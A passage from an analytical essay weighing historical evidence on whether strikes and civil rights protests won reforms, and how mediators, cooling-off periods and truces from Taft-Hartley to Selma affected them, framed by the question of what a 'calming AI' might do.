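Strikes became much less deadly. *Striking Deaths* counts at least 270 fatal American strikes between 1877 and 1947, and finds that strike deaths were far rarer afterward. In 1969, the labor scholars Philip Taft and Philip Ross called American labor history the bloodiest of any industrial nation. They counted 29 deaths in labor disputes from 1947 through 1962 and reported that attacks on strikers by company guards had nearly disappeared.

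Taft and Ross found that violence was worst when a company refused to recognize a union or tried to destroy one. In *Violence in American Labor Disputes* (1966), Taft had also concluded that strikes by recognized unions seldom turned violent. This supports Wagner's theory, but police forces and employers changed in other ways over those decades, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the causes.

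They also found that violence rarely helped strikers, and that the most violent strikes usually ended in defeat. This is evidence for calming, at least the kind Murphy practiced. But violence was most likely where employers were most determined to resist, and unions might have lost to those employers even without violence.

### Eighty days to cool off

Congress responded to the strikes of 1945 and 1946 by passing the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947, which restricted strikes and took back some of what unions had gained. The sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who credit disruption with most of what poor people have won, recognize that the Act was a significant defeat for labor. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* criticizes them for ignoring that it was a response to the largest strike wave in the country's history. The Act also expanded mediation by setting up the Federal Mediation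 and Conciliation Service, an independent agency that offers mediators to both sides.

The Congressional Research Service's *The UPS-Teamsters Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley's National Emergency Provisions* (2023) describes the Taft-Hartley Act's emergency procedure. A president who thinks a strike or lockout would endanger national health or safety appoints a board to report the facts. The government can then ask a federal court to stop the strike or lockout for 80 days, during which both sides must try to settle. If they have not settled after 60 days, the board reports again, the employer makes a final offer, and the workers vote on it. If the workers reject the offer, they may strike.

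The labor scholar Rehmus notes that the board may describe the dispute but may not recommend terms. The court considers whether the stoppage is dangerous, and neither body has to decide whether the workers deserve a raise.

Presidents have used the procedure 37 times. About half of those disputes ended in agreement, and in nine the workers went on to strike, according to official figures reported by Fortune (2024). Members of a Seattle longshore local say on the website Unofficial ILWU Local 19 that 30% of the injunctions produced no settlement in the time allowed. By either count, a deal often followed the pause. But most strikes end in a deal eventually, and nobody knows how many of these disputes would have settled just as quickly without a court order.

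The 1959 steel strike shows how a deal can follow a pause without resulting from it. About half a million steelworkers had been out since July, partly because the companies wanted to change work rules that protected jobs. When President Dwight Eisenhower sought an injunction, Time's *The Economy* described the dispute as "hotter than ever" and noted that mediators could call the two sides back to the table but could not make them bargain. The Supreme Court upheld the injunction in November. Its opinion, published by Justia, described the law's purpose as keeping vital production going while the two sides kept trying to settle.

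The steelworkers and the companies settled in January 1960, about three weeks before the injunction was due to expire. The workers were expected to reject the companies' final offer and could then have struck again in an election year. In the settlement, they kept their work rules. The cooling-off period restored steel production, but its approaching end probably did more to produce the settlement.

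LeRoy and Johnson think such pauses usually left strikes with little power. They argue that injunctions turned public opinion against strong unions in steel, longshoring and shipping, and that these unions nearly always lost the strike and lost ground in bargaining. The 1960 steel settlement doesn't fit that claim well. LeRoy and Johnson also suggest that the injunctions made other unions timid and so contributed to the long decline in strikes. Large stoppages fell from 381 in 1970 to 17 in 1999.

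The dates make this second claim doubtful. Time's *The Law* counted 28 requests for injunctions in the Act's first 24 years, so presidents had made most of their requests by 1971. The number of large strikes then rose to 424 in 1974 and did not begin its long fall until the end of the decade. Foreign competition and Ronald Reagan's firing of more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981 are at least as plausible explanations for that fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1969) compiled a history of the first 29 emergency disputes, and a better test would match each with a similar strike in which no president intervened.

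In March 1978, a judge issued a cooling-off order at President Jimmy Carter's request, requiring striking coal miners to return to work. Most stayed out, and the judge declined to extend the order. The miners ratified a contract later that month.

### What recent strikes have won

Teacher strikes now provide some of the best evidence on whether strikes work, because thousands of school districts report their spending every year. Lyon and colleagues used about 90,000 news articles and other records to identify 745 teacher strikes in 27 states between 2007 and 2024. They compared pay changes in districts that had a strike with pay changes in districts that did not.

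Five years after a strike, teachers' pay and benefits were 6% ($7,629 a year) higher than they would otherwise have been. The pupil-teacher ratio also fell by half a student. The money came from new revenue, not from cuts elsewhere in the schools' budgets. On average, test scores hardly changed, although strikes of ten days or more temporarily lowered math scores. Most strikes were much shorter, and the most common length was one day.

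This comparison could mislead if teachers tend to strike just when their district is about to raise spending anyway. The result held with several comparison groups, which makes that less likely but does not rule it out. An earlier version of the study, *The Causes and Consequences of U.S. Teacher Strikes*, put the gain at 8%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the data and methods.

Teachers may also be unusual among strikers. Lyon and colleagues cite research finding that American strikes in general have not raised real wages on average since the air traffic controllers' defeat. Unlike a factory owner, a school district cannot move its work abroad. Teachers also strike partly to send a message to voters and legislators. Brookings' *The resurgence and impacts of teacher strikes* reports that strikes affect which issues candidates advertise on, especially close to an election, and that a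 district's first strike has more effect than later ones.

That message could have backfired, since a school strike leaves parents looking for childcare. Hertel-Fernandez, Naidu and Reich (2019) surveyed residents of the states that had statewide walkouts in 2018 and compared parents of school-age children with other people. The parents, whom the strikes inconvenienced most, became more supportive of the teachers. Americans had disliked the sit-downs of 1937, so disruption does not always affect opinion in the same way. Unlike the sit-down strikers, the teachers had not occupied their workplaces, and many parents knew them personally.

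Teachers had no legal right to strike in 37 states, including West Virginia, where the 2018 wave of teacher strikes began. Four school days into the West Virginia strike, the governor and union leaders announced a 5% raise, and the governor called for a day of cooling off before schools reopened. The teachers refused to go back until the legislature passed the raise. The state senate then tried to cut it to 4%, and the teachers stayed out several more days until they got the full 5%.

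### Keeping the strike or replacing it

In 2023, drivers and warehouse workers at the delivery company UPS authorized a strike if they had no contract by July 31. Six days before the deadline, the company and their union reached a deal that raised the minimum wage for part-time workers from $16.20 to $21 an hour, so the workers never went on strike. Wagner had hoped for this kind of calm, in which workers can strike but don't need to.

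Dockworkers voluntarily paused their October 2024 strike after winning a large concession. President Joe Biden declined to use Taft-Hartley, and after three days the employers offered a raise of about 62% over six years. The union then suspended the strike until January while the two sides negotiated over automation. The workers could strike again when the pause ended, but the two sides reached a full agreement before then.

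Congress has gone further with the railroads. By 2022 it had intervened in 18 rail disputes to prevent strikes, sometimes by imposing binding arbitration, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Congress Has Intervened 18 Times in Railroad Labor Negotiations* (2022). That December it imposed a contract that members of four of the twelve rail unions had voted down. The contract included large raises but not the paid sick leave the workers wanted, which many of them later got in separate agreements.

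An imposed settlement can favor workers. In 1916, Congress gave railroad workers an eight-hour day to prevent a national strike, though the workers had to threaten that strike first. Many states forbid police officers and firefighters to strike but let an arbitrator set their pay if talks fail, so the employer can't refuse a raise on its own.

A mediator who only asks workers to stand down gives them nothing comparable. Even Taft-Hartley's pause has an end date, includes a vote and leaves workers free to strike afterward. The cooling-off period that Attorney General Robert Kennedy requested from civil rights activists in 1961 had none of these terms.

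## What happened when officials tried to calm the civil rights movement?

On February 1, 1960, four black students sat down at the whites-only lunch counter at Woolworth's in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked for coffee. When the staff refused to serve them, they opened their schoolbooks and studied until the store closed, as the historian William Chafe recounts in *A Protest 50 Years Ago That Changed History* (2010). By Saturday hundreds of students were filling the downtown counters, white youths were heckling them, and someone had phoned in a bomb threat. The students agreed to stop for two weeks so the stores and the city could negotiate.

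Over the next five years, officials in several Southern cities tried to slow, redirect or contain the civil rights movement. Their efforts are the closest historical test of what a calming AI might do, and the results varied.

### Greensboro and the uses of courtesy

Greensboro's mayor asked Edward Zane, a textile executive on the city council, to find a settlement. Zane's committee invited letters from the public, and most of the roughly 2,000 people who wrote were willing to see the lunch counters desegregated. The store managers still refused. The students extended their two-week truce to almost two months, then went back to the counters on April 1. Police arrested 45 of them later that month, black residents boycotted the stores, and Woolworth's gave in and desegregated its counter on July 25.

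Zane seems to have been sincere, and his letters gave the managers reason to think that white customers would mind desegregation less than the managers feared. But the stores made no acceptable offer while the students stayed away, and desegregated only after losing sales through the spring. Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, found a similar pattern across the South, where sit-ins made a city much more likely to desegregate its lunch counters.

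Chafe (1996) argues in *Civilities and Civil Rights*, first published in 1980, that white residents of Greensboro used the Southern tradition of civility to keep black protest in check, delaying change for years. They were proud of their manners, and the city had never had a lynching, as American Heritage's *Civilities And Civil Rights* notes. White leaders would receive a black delegation politely and promise to study its complaint. If the delegates came back angry, they had broken the rules of polite society, and white leaders could discuss their behavior instead of the complaint.

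Greensboro's schools are Chafe's best example. In May 1954, the day after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation, the city's school board announced that it would comply. Three years later it admitted six black pupils to white schools. The city did not fully desegregate its schools until 1971, later than many cities that had resisted loudly. North Carolina's Pearsall Plan helped make this delay possible by letting districts admit a few black pupils while leaving the system as it was.

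William Snider, a Greensboro newspaper editor, disagreed. In a column about Chafe's book, Snider (1980) argued that the state "would have suffered far more racial turmoil" without the plan, and that civility and civil rights were compatible. He had a point about turmoil. Officials in Prince Edward County, Virginia, closed their public schools for five years to avoid integrating them, and black children there were harmed most. But Snider judged the plan by how calm the state stayed, while Chafe was concerned with how many black children got into the schools. An AI designed to reduce hostility would have rated Greensboro highly throughout the 1950s.

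Most of the city's restaurants and theaters stayed segregated after the lunch counters opened. In May and June 1963, thousands of people marched and police arrested more than 1,000 of them. The mayor then publicly asked businesses to serve everyone.

### How protesters trained themselves to stay calm

The movement had its own ways of de-escalating. In Nashville, Tennessee, James Lawson, a divinity student who had studied Gandhi's methods in India, began running workshops for students in 1959. Some played white attackers, shouting insults, blowing smoke in the others' faces and pulling them off their chairs. The others practiced staying in their seats, protecting their heads and not answering back. When the sit-ins began, the organizers gave students written rules to sit straight, face the counter, and not strike back or curse.

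This training kept the protesters from violence and abuse but not from disruption, which it probably made more effective. On February 27, 1960, white youths attacked students at the Nashville lunch counters, and police arrested about 80 of the students. As officers led one group away, another sat down in its place, which an untrained crowd could hardly have done.

Nashville's mayor also appointed a committee, which proposed in April that each store divide its counter into a whites-only section and a section for everyone. An agreement seeker might well have drafted this compromise, since it gave each side half of what it wanted. The students rejected it because it would have kept a whites-only section. They and their supporters continued a boycott of downtown stores.

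On April 19, a bomb wrecked the home of the students' lawyer, Z. Alexander Looby. Thousands of people walked in near silence to city hall, where a student, Diane Nash, asked the mayor whether he thought it was wrong to discriminate against someone because of race. He said he did. The Nashville stores began serving black customers on May 10, eleven weeks before Woolworth's did in Greensboro. Comparing two cities can't establish that refusing a truce was the reason, because Nashville's protesters were also better trained. But Nash's question was polite, and it put the mayor under more pressure than almost anything else in the campaign.

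### Robert Kennedy's cooling-off period

In May 1961, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), led by James Farmer, sent black and white volunteers south by bus to test Supreme Court rulings against segregation in interstate travel. The Freedom Riders were exercising a legal right. A mob in Anniston, Alabama, burned one of their buses on May 14, and Klansmen beat the riders on another when it reached Birmingham.

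Burke Marshall ran the Justice Department's civil rights division. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Eyes on the Prize; Interview with Burke Marshall*, he said the FBI had known beforehand that the Klan would attack the Freedom Riders in Birmingham and that the police would stay away, but had told nobody else in the department. When the first riders gave up, students from Nashville took their place. Alabama's governor promised President John F. Kennedy's representative, John Seigenthaler, that the state would protect them. The police withdrew in Montgomery anyway, and a mob beat the riders and knocked Seigenthaler unconscious.

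On May 24, with more riders on their way to Mississippi, Attorney General Robert Kennedy called for a cooling-off period. In his *Statement by the Honorable Robert F. Kennedy* (1961), he warned that innocent people might be hurt because "a mob asks no questions", and said travelers would be wise to delay their trips until the danger had passed. He set no date for the trips to resume and offered the riders nothing in return.

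Farmer answered that black Americans had been "cooling off for 350 years", according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *We've Been 'Cooling Off' for 350 Years!*. Joseph Perkins, who had been on the bus that burned at Anniston, gave a more practical reason in The Harvard Crimson's *Freedom Rider Raps 'Cooling Off,' Tells 300 Marchers of Bus-Burning*. If the riders stopped now, he said, it would look as though violence had stopped them. Bryn Mawr College's *Letter From a Freedom Rider* (2021) likewise argues that a pause would concede that lawbreakers could shut down a lawful protest. This is a good argument, because if mobs can get a protest suspended by attacking it, they have a reason to attack the next one.

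Kennedy had a serious reason to want calm, since the riders could easily have died at Anniston. He also wanted to spare the country embarrassment abroad. According to PBS, he agreed with Senator James Eastland that Mississippi could jail the riders as long as nobody beat them. Police in Jackson arrested them as they entered the segregated waiting rooms, and the state sent many to Parchman, its notorious prison farm. The deal prevented bloodshed by letting Mississippi punish people for doing something legal. More riders came all summer, and Jackson's police arrested over 300.

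On May 29, five days after his statement, Kennedy asked the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated bus companies, to ban segregation in terminals. The ICC issued the order in September, and it took effect on November 1. Marshall said the rides were the "catalyst". The government had previously had to sue over each station separately, but the order worked "as if we'd sued everybody at once".

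Quieter methods had some effect before the rides. The president of Tuskegee Institute, a black college in Alabama, had visited Marshall to complain about segregated airports, and Marshall was already working on the problem. But the department was not doing the same for bus stations. The ICC had ruled against segregated seating on interstate buses in 1955, but much of the South had ignored the ruling.

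Kennedy could have offered the riders the ICC petition on May 24 in exchange for a pause. They got the petition within a week without giving up anything.

The administration also hoped activists would put more effort into registering voters. Many young activists took this as an attempt to lead them away from protest. Marshall denied it, saying that voting was where the government had the clearest legal authority to help. Registering voters was no safer than protest in Mississippi. In September 1961, a state legislator there shot and killed Herbert Lee, a black farmer who had been helping with a registration drive.

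### The polite police chief of Albany

On the day the ICC order took effect, black students tested it at the bus station in Albany, Georgia. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), which had grown out of the sit-ins, had recently sent organizers to the city. Local black groups joined the organizers in the Albany Movement, which set out to desegregate the whole community, including its parks, hospitals and juries.

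Laurie Pritchett, the police chief, had told his officers to avoid violence in public and to charge protesters with offenses such as disorderly conduct. According to SaportaReport, arrests under the segregation ordinances would have invited federal intervention. He had also arranged to use jails in the surrounding counties so that his own would not fill up. Scalawag's *Police and the Silent Majority* (2016) argues that these quiet arrests kept the protests out of the news and preserved segregation without anyone having to defend it.

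In January 1962, 18-year-old Ola Mae Quarterman sat near the front of a city bus and told the driver she had paid her "damn twenty cents". The authorities jailed her for her language and said nothing about her seat.

Officials in Albany also used a truce. In December 1961, with hundreds of protesters, including Martin Luther King Jr., in jail, the city promised to desegregate the stations, release the prisoners and form a biracial committee. The King Institute's *Pritchett, Laurie* reports that the protesters stopped demonstrating and the city then stalled. King had accepted bail because he believed there was an agreement. He went back to jail the following July, intending to stay there to apply pressure, but someone paid his fine anonymously, and King said he was "not happy to be out".

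Later that month, black teenagers threw rocks at the police. Pritchett asked reporters whether they had seen the "nonviolent rocks", and King suspended the demonstrations for a day of penance. He left Albany in August without winning any concessions from the city.

Pritchett did more to keep violence away from the cameras than to prevent it. Guards at a jail in a nearby county knocked down Marion King, who was pregnant and had brought food for prisoners. She later lost the baby. The county sheriff beat her brother-in-law, the movement's lawyer C. B. King, with a cane. Martin Luther King, who was no relation, later accused Pritchett of using "the moral means of nonviolence to maintain the immoral ends of racial injustice".

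Of the explanations for why the Albany campaign stalled, the sociologist Steven Barkan's gives the most reason to worry about calming AI. He compared protest campaigns in several Southern communities and found that the movement lost where white officials used the law against it and avoided violence. Arrests, bail and trials used up the protesters' money and time, and outsiders saw nothing that made them demand federal action.

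McAdam (1983), in *Tactical Innovation and the Pace of Insurgency*, describes a longer contest in which protesters invent a tactic that makes up for their lack of power, their opponents learn to counter it, and the protesters need a new one. McAdam counted civil rights events in summaries of New York Times stories from 1955 to 1970. Activity peaked when protesters introduced new tactics and fell as their opponents adapted. Pritchett's mass arrests fit this pattern well. But the newspaper was more likely to report dramatic events, so activity may not have fallen as much as the counts suggest during some of the lulls.

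Other explanations focus more on the movement's own problems. Marshall remembered it as "splintered", with unclear aims, and thought it had petered out more than it was stopped. New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Albany Movement* also describes divisions among black residents, and reports that King ran out of willing marchers before Pritchett ran out of jail space. Nelligan's *The Albany Movement and the Limits of Nonviolent Protest in Albany, Georgia* blames a model of protest that needed more dedication from the public than it could get.

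These explanations overlap, because a campaign that needs a steady supply of people willing to go to jail is especially vulnerable to a police chief with plenty of cells. The police in Greensboro were also fairly restrained, yet the students there won, because they were asking a few stores for one thing and could cost them money until they agreed. In Albany the protesters wanted many things, and most of them depended on a city commission that few black residents could vote for. A boycott there hurt the bus company enough that it was ready to desegregate, but the commission would not agree, and the company went out of business.

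Legal control alone was probably not enough to defeat a protest, but it worked well against a broad campaign that needed outside help. It worked without the beatings that an AI meant to de-escalate only violence would be designed to detect.

Some of Albany's activists never accepted that they had lost. Charles Sherrod of SNCC said that after King left, "we didn't skip one beat". Two months later, a black businessman forced a runoff for a seat on the city commission. In the spring of 1963 the commission repealed the city's segregation laws, though this did not force restaurants to serve black customers. *Settling Down for the Long Haul* (Wall, 2018) treats King's visit as a brief episode in a local struggle that lasted for decades.

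### Birmingham's second truce

King and his staff chose a narrower target in Birmingham in 1963, the downtown stores. According to Time's *Freedom--Now*, a black boycott of the merchants had lasted more than a year and was 90% effective.

David Vann, a young lawyer who had organized the petition drive for the new city government, was one of the white moderates who had wanted King to wait for Bull Connor's removal. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Eyes on the Prize; Interview with David Vann*, he said he had been upset with King for not giving the moderates "a chance to prove what we could do".

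Vann also described how the moderates' effort began. When Klansmen beat the Freedom Riders in Birmingham in 1961, a photograph of the attack ran on front pages around the world. Sidney Smyer, the incoming president of the chamber of commerce, saw it at a Rotary convention in Tokyo. Vann thought the picture did as much as anything to convince Smyer that Birmingham had to change. Smyer went home and formed the committee that led to the change of government. If Vann remembered this correctly, the patient, democratic process that the moderates wanted to protect grew partly out of a disruptive protest.

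For most of April, Connor's police made arrests, usually without much public violence, and the campaign ran short of volunteers, as it had in Albany. Nelligan thinks the campaign nearly failed. Then the organizers recruited schoolchildren, who began marching on May 2. The next day Connor used dogs and fire hoses on them. Vann was on the telephone with a black businessman who had been complaining about King. The man looked out, saw the hoses rolling a little girl down the street, and said he couldn't talk any longer. Vann said the black community was united behind King from that moment.

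Marshall had come from Washington to mediate. Most of the white businessmen would not meet King, and some would not meet any black person, so Marshall carried proposals from one meeting to the next. The businessmen could not desegregate the schools or hire black police officers, and neither of the city's rival governments could make reliable promises. The black negotiators therefore limited their demands to what the stores controlled. Marshall's mediation was useful because, without it, the two sides might have kept arguing over things that nobody in the negotiations could deliver.

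The marches continued during the talks. The children had filled the jails, and the sheriff warned the businessmen that he would have to hold the next prisoners behind barbed wire in a football stadium, in front of television cameras. Adult marchers had trained to go limp and not hit back, but the children had less training, and one day a group of them broke away and ran through downtown. Vann said this frightened some of the businessmen. The campaign put pressure on them through its discipline, and also through the risk that this discipline would break down.

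King refused to settle while his followers were still in jail. Vann recalled that the United Automobile Workers lent $300,000 to secure their bail. The two sides announced an agreement on May 10. Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Truce* gives its terms:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Stores desegregate fitting rooms | 3 days after demonstrations end |
| Business leaders set up a committee on race and jobs | 15 days after demonstrations end |
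| Stores remove segregation signs from restrooms and drinking fountains | 30 days after a court decides which city government is legal |
| Stores begin desegregating lunch counters | 60 days after that decision |
| Stores employ at least one black salesperson or cashier | 60 days after that decision |

The merchants had broken their September 1962 promise about the signs because, according to Vann, Connor had threatened to arrest them if they kept it. A mediator who dealt only with the merchants would have missed the person who could block the deal. The new agreement tied the most sensitive steps to Connor's departure, which supports the clergymen's view that his removal mattered. But it also set deadlines, and the merchants now knew what would happen if they missed them.

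The deal almost collapsed. The local leader Fred Shuttlesworth thought King was settling for too little, and the wording was vague. Vann remembered a promise of three black clerks, but when someone asked Shuttlesworth why he had accepted so few, he said he had meant three in every store.

The sixty-day cooling-off period survived another test soon afterward, when the school board punished more than 1,000 students for marching. Shuttlesworth's supporters handed out leaflets urging a school boycott. Vann telephoned King's aide Andrew Young, who agreed that a boycott would break the cooling-off period. King arrived by five o'clock and persuaded a courtyard full of teenagers to go back to class. Vann thought this proved to white leaders that King would honor an agreement.

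The night after the settlement, segregationists bombed the motel where King had been staying and his brother's house, and some black residents rioted. In June, President Kennedy proposed the bill that became the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to Bhamwiki, the fear of more riots moved the administration most. Marshall instead credited the sight of white resistance to small steps toward equality, and Klarman (1994) also traces the civil rights laws to violent Southern resistance. Both the fear of riots and the images of white resistance could have mattered, but only the images were part of King's plan.

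On the day of the settlement, Robert Kennedy said Birmingham had shown "the importance of getting a dialogue", according to Realtime1960s' *Justice Department Hails Birmingham Settlement*. Yet by Marshall's account, almost none of the white negotiators would talk to King even when the jails were full. The dialogue was valuable, but the businessmen joined it because of the boycott and the marches.

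### LeRoy Collins on the bridge at Selma

The Civil Rights Act created a federal agency, the Community Relations Service, to help communities settle racial disputes. *Civil Rights Mediation in the United States* (Salem and Salem, 2007) reports that some of its supporters in Congress hoped the agency would prevent the violence that accompanied civil rights protests. Its first director, LeRoy Collins, had become governor of Florida in 1955 as a segregationist and left that office as an integrationist, according to Florida Memory's *When LeRoy Collins Went to Selma* (2017).

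In early 1965, King's organization was campaigning for voting rights in Selma, Alabama. The city's public safety director, Wilson Baker, favored Pritchett's methods. But Sheriff Jim Clark controlled the courthouse where people had to register, and he had a temper like Connor's. On March 7, Clark's men and state troopers attacked about 600 marchers with clubs and tear gas at the Edmund Pettus Bridge. Television networks showed footage of the attack that night. King called on clergy from across the country to join a second march two days later.

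Federal judge Frank Johnson then ordered the marchers to wait until he could hold a hearing. Justice Department officials and Collins, whom President Lyndon Johnson had sent to Selma, urged King to call off the march. King refused, partly because hundreds of angry people had already come to march and might have gone without him.

So Collins proposed instead that the marchers cross the bridge, stop in front of the troopers, pray and turn around. He took the plan to Clark and the head of the state troopers, who agreed not to attack if the marchers kept to it. King told Collins he would try, but could not promise that everyone would follow him. On March 9, about 1,500 people crossed the bridge, knelt and went back, and the troopers left them alone.

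Most marchers had known nothing about the plan. Some, especially in SNCC, felt King had betrayed them. A mediator who makes a secret deal with a leader should expect that reaction. The deal protected people only on the bridge. That night, white men in Selma beat James Reeb, a white minister who had answered King's call, and he died two days later.

But the campaign kept its momentum. Judge Johnson began his hearing on March 11 and approved a full march on March 17. By then the president had asked Congress for a voting rights law, borrowing the movement's words, "we shall overcome". Thousands of people left Selma for Montgomery on March 21 with soldiers protecting them. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that August.

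Collins got a better result than Robert Kennedy had in 1961 largely because he asked for less. The marchers still marched and kept all their demands, the troopers had to restrain themselves too, and everyone knew a judge was about to hear the case. He also intervened after the country had seen the first attack. If he had arranged the same truce on March 7, he would have spared dozens of people serious injuries, and there would have been no film of troopers clubbing them. The administration was already drafting a voting rights bill, so Congress might have passed one eventually, but it would probably have taken longer.

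Collins had walked alongside the marchers to help keep the peace, and a photographer took his picture with King. When he ran for the Senate in Florida in 1968, his opponents used the picture against him. He lost and never held elected office again.

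## How strong is the evidence that disruption produces reform?

Congress passed the Voting Rights Act five months after the attack on the marchers at Selma. Researchers can't isolate how much the marches contributed, because they can't observe what would have happened in 1965 without them. Instead, they study many protests and compare the places, months or people the protests reached with those they didn't reach.

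These comparisons can mislead because campaigners organize where they have members, money and some hope of winning. A city that desegregated after sit-ins might already have been readier to change than a city where students never dared to hold one. The comparisons can also understate the effect of disruption. If people riot only where everything else has failed, riots will look useless even if they help a little.

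White residents of counties that had civil rights protests in the 1960s are more racially liberal today, but the evidence that the protests caused this is weaker than it once looked. The number of college students in a county in 1960 also predicts how liberal its white residents are now. When researchers controlled for the number of students, the estimated effect of protest shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant in most versions of the test.

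Possible causes of reform also tend to occur together. In 1960 a store manager might have faced a sit-in, a boycott, an anxious mayor and a mediator's offer in the same month. A protest can also succeed by one measure and fail by another, so it helps to assess its effects on attention, votes, opinion and policy separately.

### Getting noticed

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He combined records of the protests with about 275,000 front-page headlines, the Congressional Record, opinion polls and county election returns. He defines "violent" protests as those in which protesters started the violence. His main source on violent protests counts property damage as well as injuries, so a riot in which people burned stores but hurt nobody would qualify.

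In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, after the Birmingham campaign, 48% did. The figure then fell almost as quickly. Concern about riots, crime and juvenile delinquency, which Wasow groups as "social control", stayed below 10% until the mid-1960s and reached about 41% in August 1967, after a summer of riots.

Some of the 1963 jump may have been a response to President Kennedy, who proposed his civil rights bill that June. To see whether protests led or followed headlines and congressional speeches, Wasow used Granger tests. These measure whether adding one day's protests improves a forecast of the next day's headlines or speeches that is based on earlier headlines or speeches alone. Nonviolent protests improved forecasts of headlines and speeches about civil rights, and violent protests improved forecasts of those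 about riots. He also tested 18 mismatched pairs, such as peaceful protests and headlines about riots, and 17 showed no connection.

These tests make it unlikely that protesters were only following politicians. But headlines and speeches also helped to forecast other trends, so influence probably ran in several directions. And because something can predict a change without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts rain, the tests are weaker evidence than proof of a cause.

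Protesters' tactics affected how newspapers described the protests. Wasow counted words in articles about 500 protests. "March" was about two and a half times as common in coverage of nonviolent protests, and "shot" was about three times as common where protesters were violent. When police attacked peaceful protesters, reporters wrote more but kept writing about rights.

If the police had been restrained, fewer people would therefore probably have read about the protests, but the coverage would still have been sympathetic. Wasow quotes a reporter who explained that a peaceful picket line in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, made a dull story because "in such situations, blood and guts are news."

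Recent experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to protest, because the researcher decides at random who hears about a protest. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) describes two by the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt. Some participants read a news article about climate activists who had blocked a Danish motorway or interrupted a televised snooker match in Britain. They were 10 to 19 percent more likely than other participants to name climate change as a major issue. Vandeweerdt adds that even large peaceful marches have difficulty getting news coverage. However, her participants answered just after reading, and the American polls of 1963 suggest that such attention can fade within months.

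### Rain, riots and the election of 1968

Wasow also tested whether protests changed how white Americans voted. He compared the same counties across the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, which removes the effect of county traits that stayed constant. He counted a county as exposed if a protest took place within 100 miles during the two years before the election. Many of his tests used only counties that were at least 90% white.

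He then looked separately at 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. on April 4, 1968.

| Protests nearby | Method | Change in Democratic vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | Same counties over three elections | Up 1.6 to 2.5 points |
| Violent | Same counties over three elections | Down 2.2 to 5.4 points |
| Violent, April 1968 | Regressions comparing counties | Down 1.6 to 1.8 points |
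| Violent, April 1968 | Rainfall | Down 5.6 to 7.9 points |

Wasow puts the full range for April 1968 at 1.5 to 7.9 points.

The rainfall method is meant to approximate an experiment. Riots might have broken out mainly where white voters were already turning against the Democrats, and then a simple comparison would make the riots look responsible for a change that was coming anyway. But people are less likely to riot in the rain, and rain is unrelated to local politics. Wasow therefore used rainfall to predict which counties would be near a riot and checked whether those predictions matched the vote in November. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

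Suppose, using invented figures, that heavy rain lowered a county's chance of being near a riot by 10 percentage points and raised its Democratic vote by half a point. Dividing 0.5 by 0.10 gives an estimate that being near a riot lowered the Democratic vote by 5 points. This is correct only if rain changed votes solely by preventing riots. If 0.3 of that half-point came about in some other way, the true reduction would be 2 points.

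For instance, rain might have kept people away from peaceful marches in King's memory. Wasow's records include only 18 black-led nonviolent protests in the four weeks after the assassination, too few to test separately.

He checked whether rain predicted votes when there were few riots to prevent. Rainfall in the first days of April, before King's death, did not predict the November vote, and neither did rainfall from April 11 to 30. Only rainfall in the week after the assassination, when about 95% of the riots happened, predicted the vote.

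That is a good check, but it does not answer every objection to using the weather. Rain falls on whole regions at once. In *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a blog post about a study of the conservative Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009, the statistician Andrew Gelman thought that for this reason the study's 2,758 counties were worth only about five or ten independent observations. Cooperman (2017), in *Randomization Inference with Rainfall Data*, also notes that rainfall in one county is highly correlated with rainfall in others. If the storms of early April 1968 covered a region that was drifting toward the Democrats for other reasons, Wasow could have mistaken that drift for an effect of having fewer riots. Repeating his test with rain from several hundred other weeks would show how often chance alone produces a result that large.

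Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies that used weather as an instrument and identified 194 other ways weather might affect the outcome. PoliSciData's *Weather Instruments Under Threat* reports that such effects, at a plausible size, would often overturn the published results. Wasow's checks partly answer this concern, since a general link between rain and voting should also have appeared in the other weeks of April.

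His rainfall estimates are three to five times as large as those from his ordinary regressions. This could be because rain made the most difference in places where riots lost the Democrats the most votes, but it could also be because the assumption about rain is wrong. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size, because the comparisons that did not use rain also showed a loss for the Democrats.

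To test whether the loss was big enough to elect Richard Nixon, Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the riots, giving the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, about two extra points in each affected county. Humphrey won about 75% of the simulations. In the most common result, he gained five states, including Illinois and Ohio, and finished with 275 electoral votes, five more than he needed. But Wasow varied the two-point figure only slightly, so the 75% leaves out most of the uncertainty about that figure. Wasow also assumed that King was not assassinated, and nobody knows what else would have been different if he had lived.

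The racial backlash that Wasow describes probably does not fully explain the politics of "law and order" either. *The Racial Politics of Mass Incarceration* (2025) reports that black as well as white Americans became more punitive after the 1960s, while crime was rising. Current Affairs (2020), in a dispute with Wasow, raised the separate issue of how a researcher's choice of question affects what people see. Wasow asks which tactics protesters should choose and largely takes white voters' reactions as given. Someone could also ask why those voters punished a party for riots it had not started.

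Even so, his results are some of the best evidence for calming. If he is right, a mediator who had prevented the riots of April 1968 would have saved lives and helped a leading sponsor of the Civil Rights Act become president. His results don't support discouraging marches, because Democrats gained votes near nonviolent protests.

Later protests also seem to have won votes. PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short term conservative backlash* describes research finding that the Democratic vote share rose by 1.2 to 1.8 points in counties that had at least one protest in 2020. Turnout did not change, so the protests apparently persuaded some voters to switch. The Tea Party study that Gelman criticized found that bigger rallies in 2009 led to more Republican votes in 2010. If both findings are right, peaceful protest helps whichever side organizes it well.

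### Unpopular protests, popular demands

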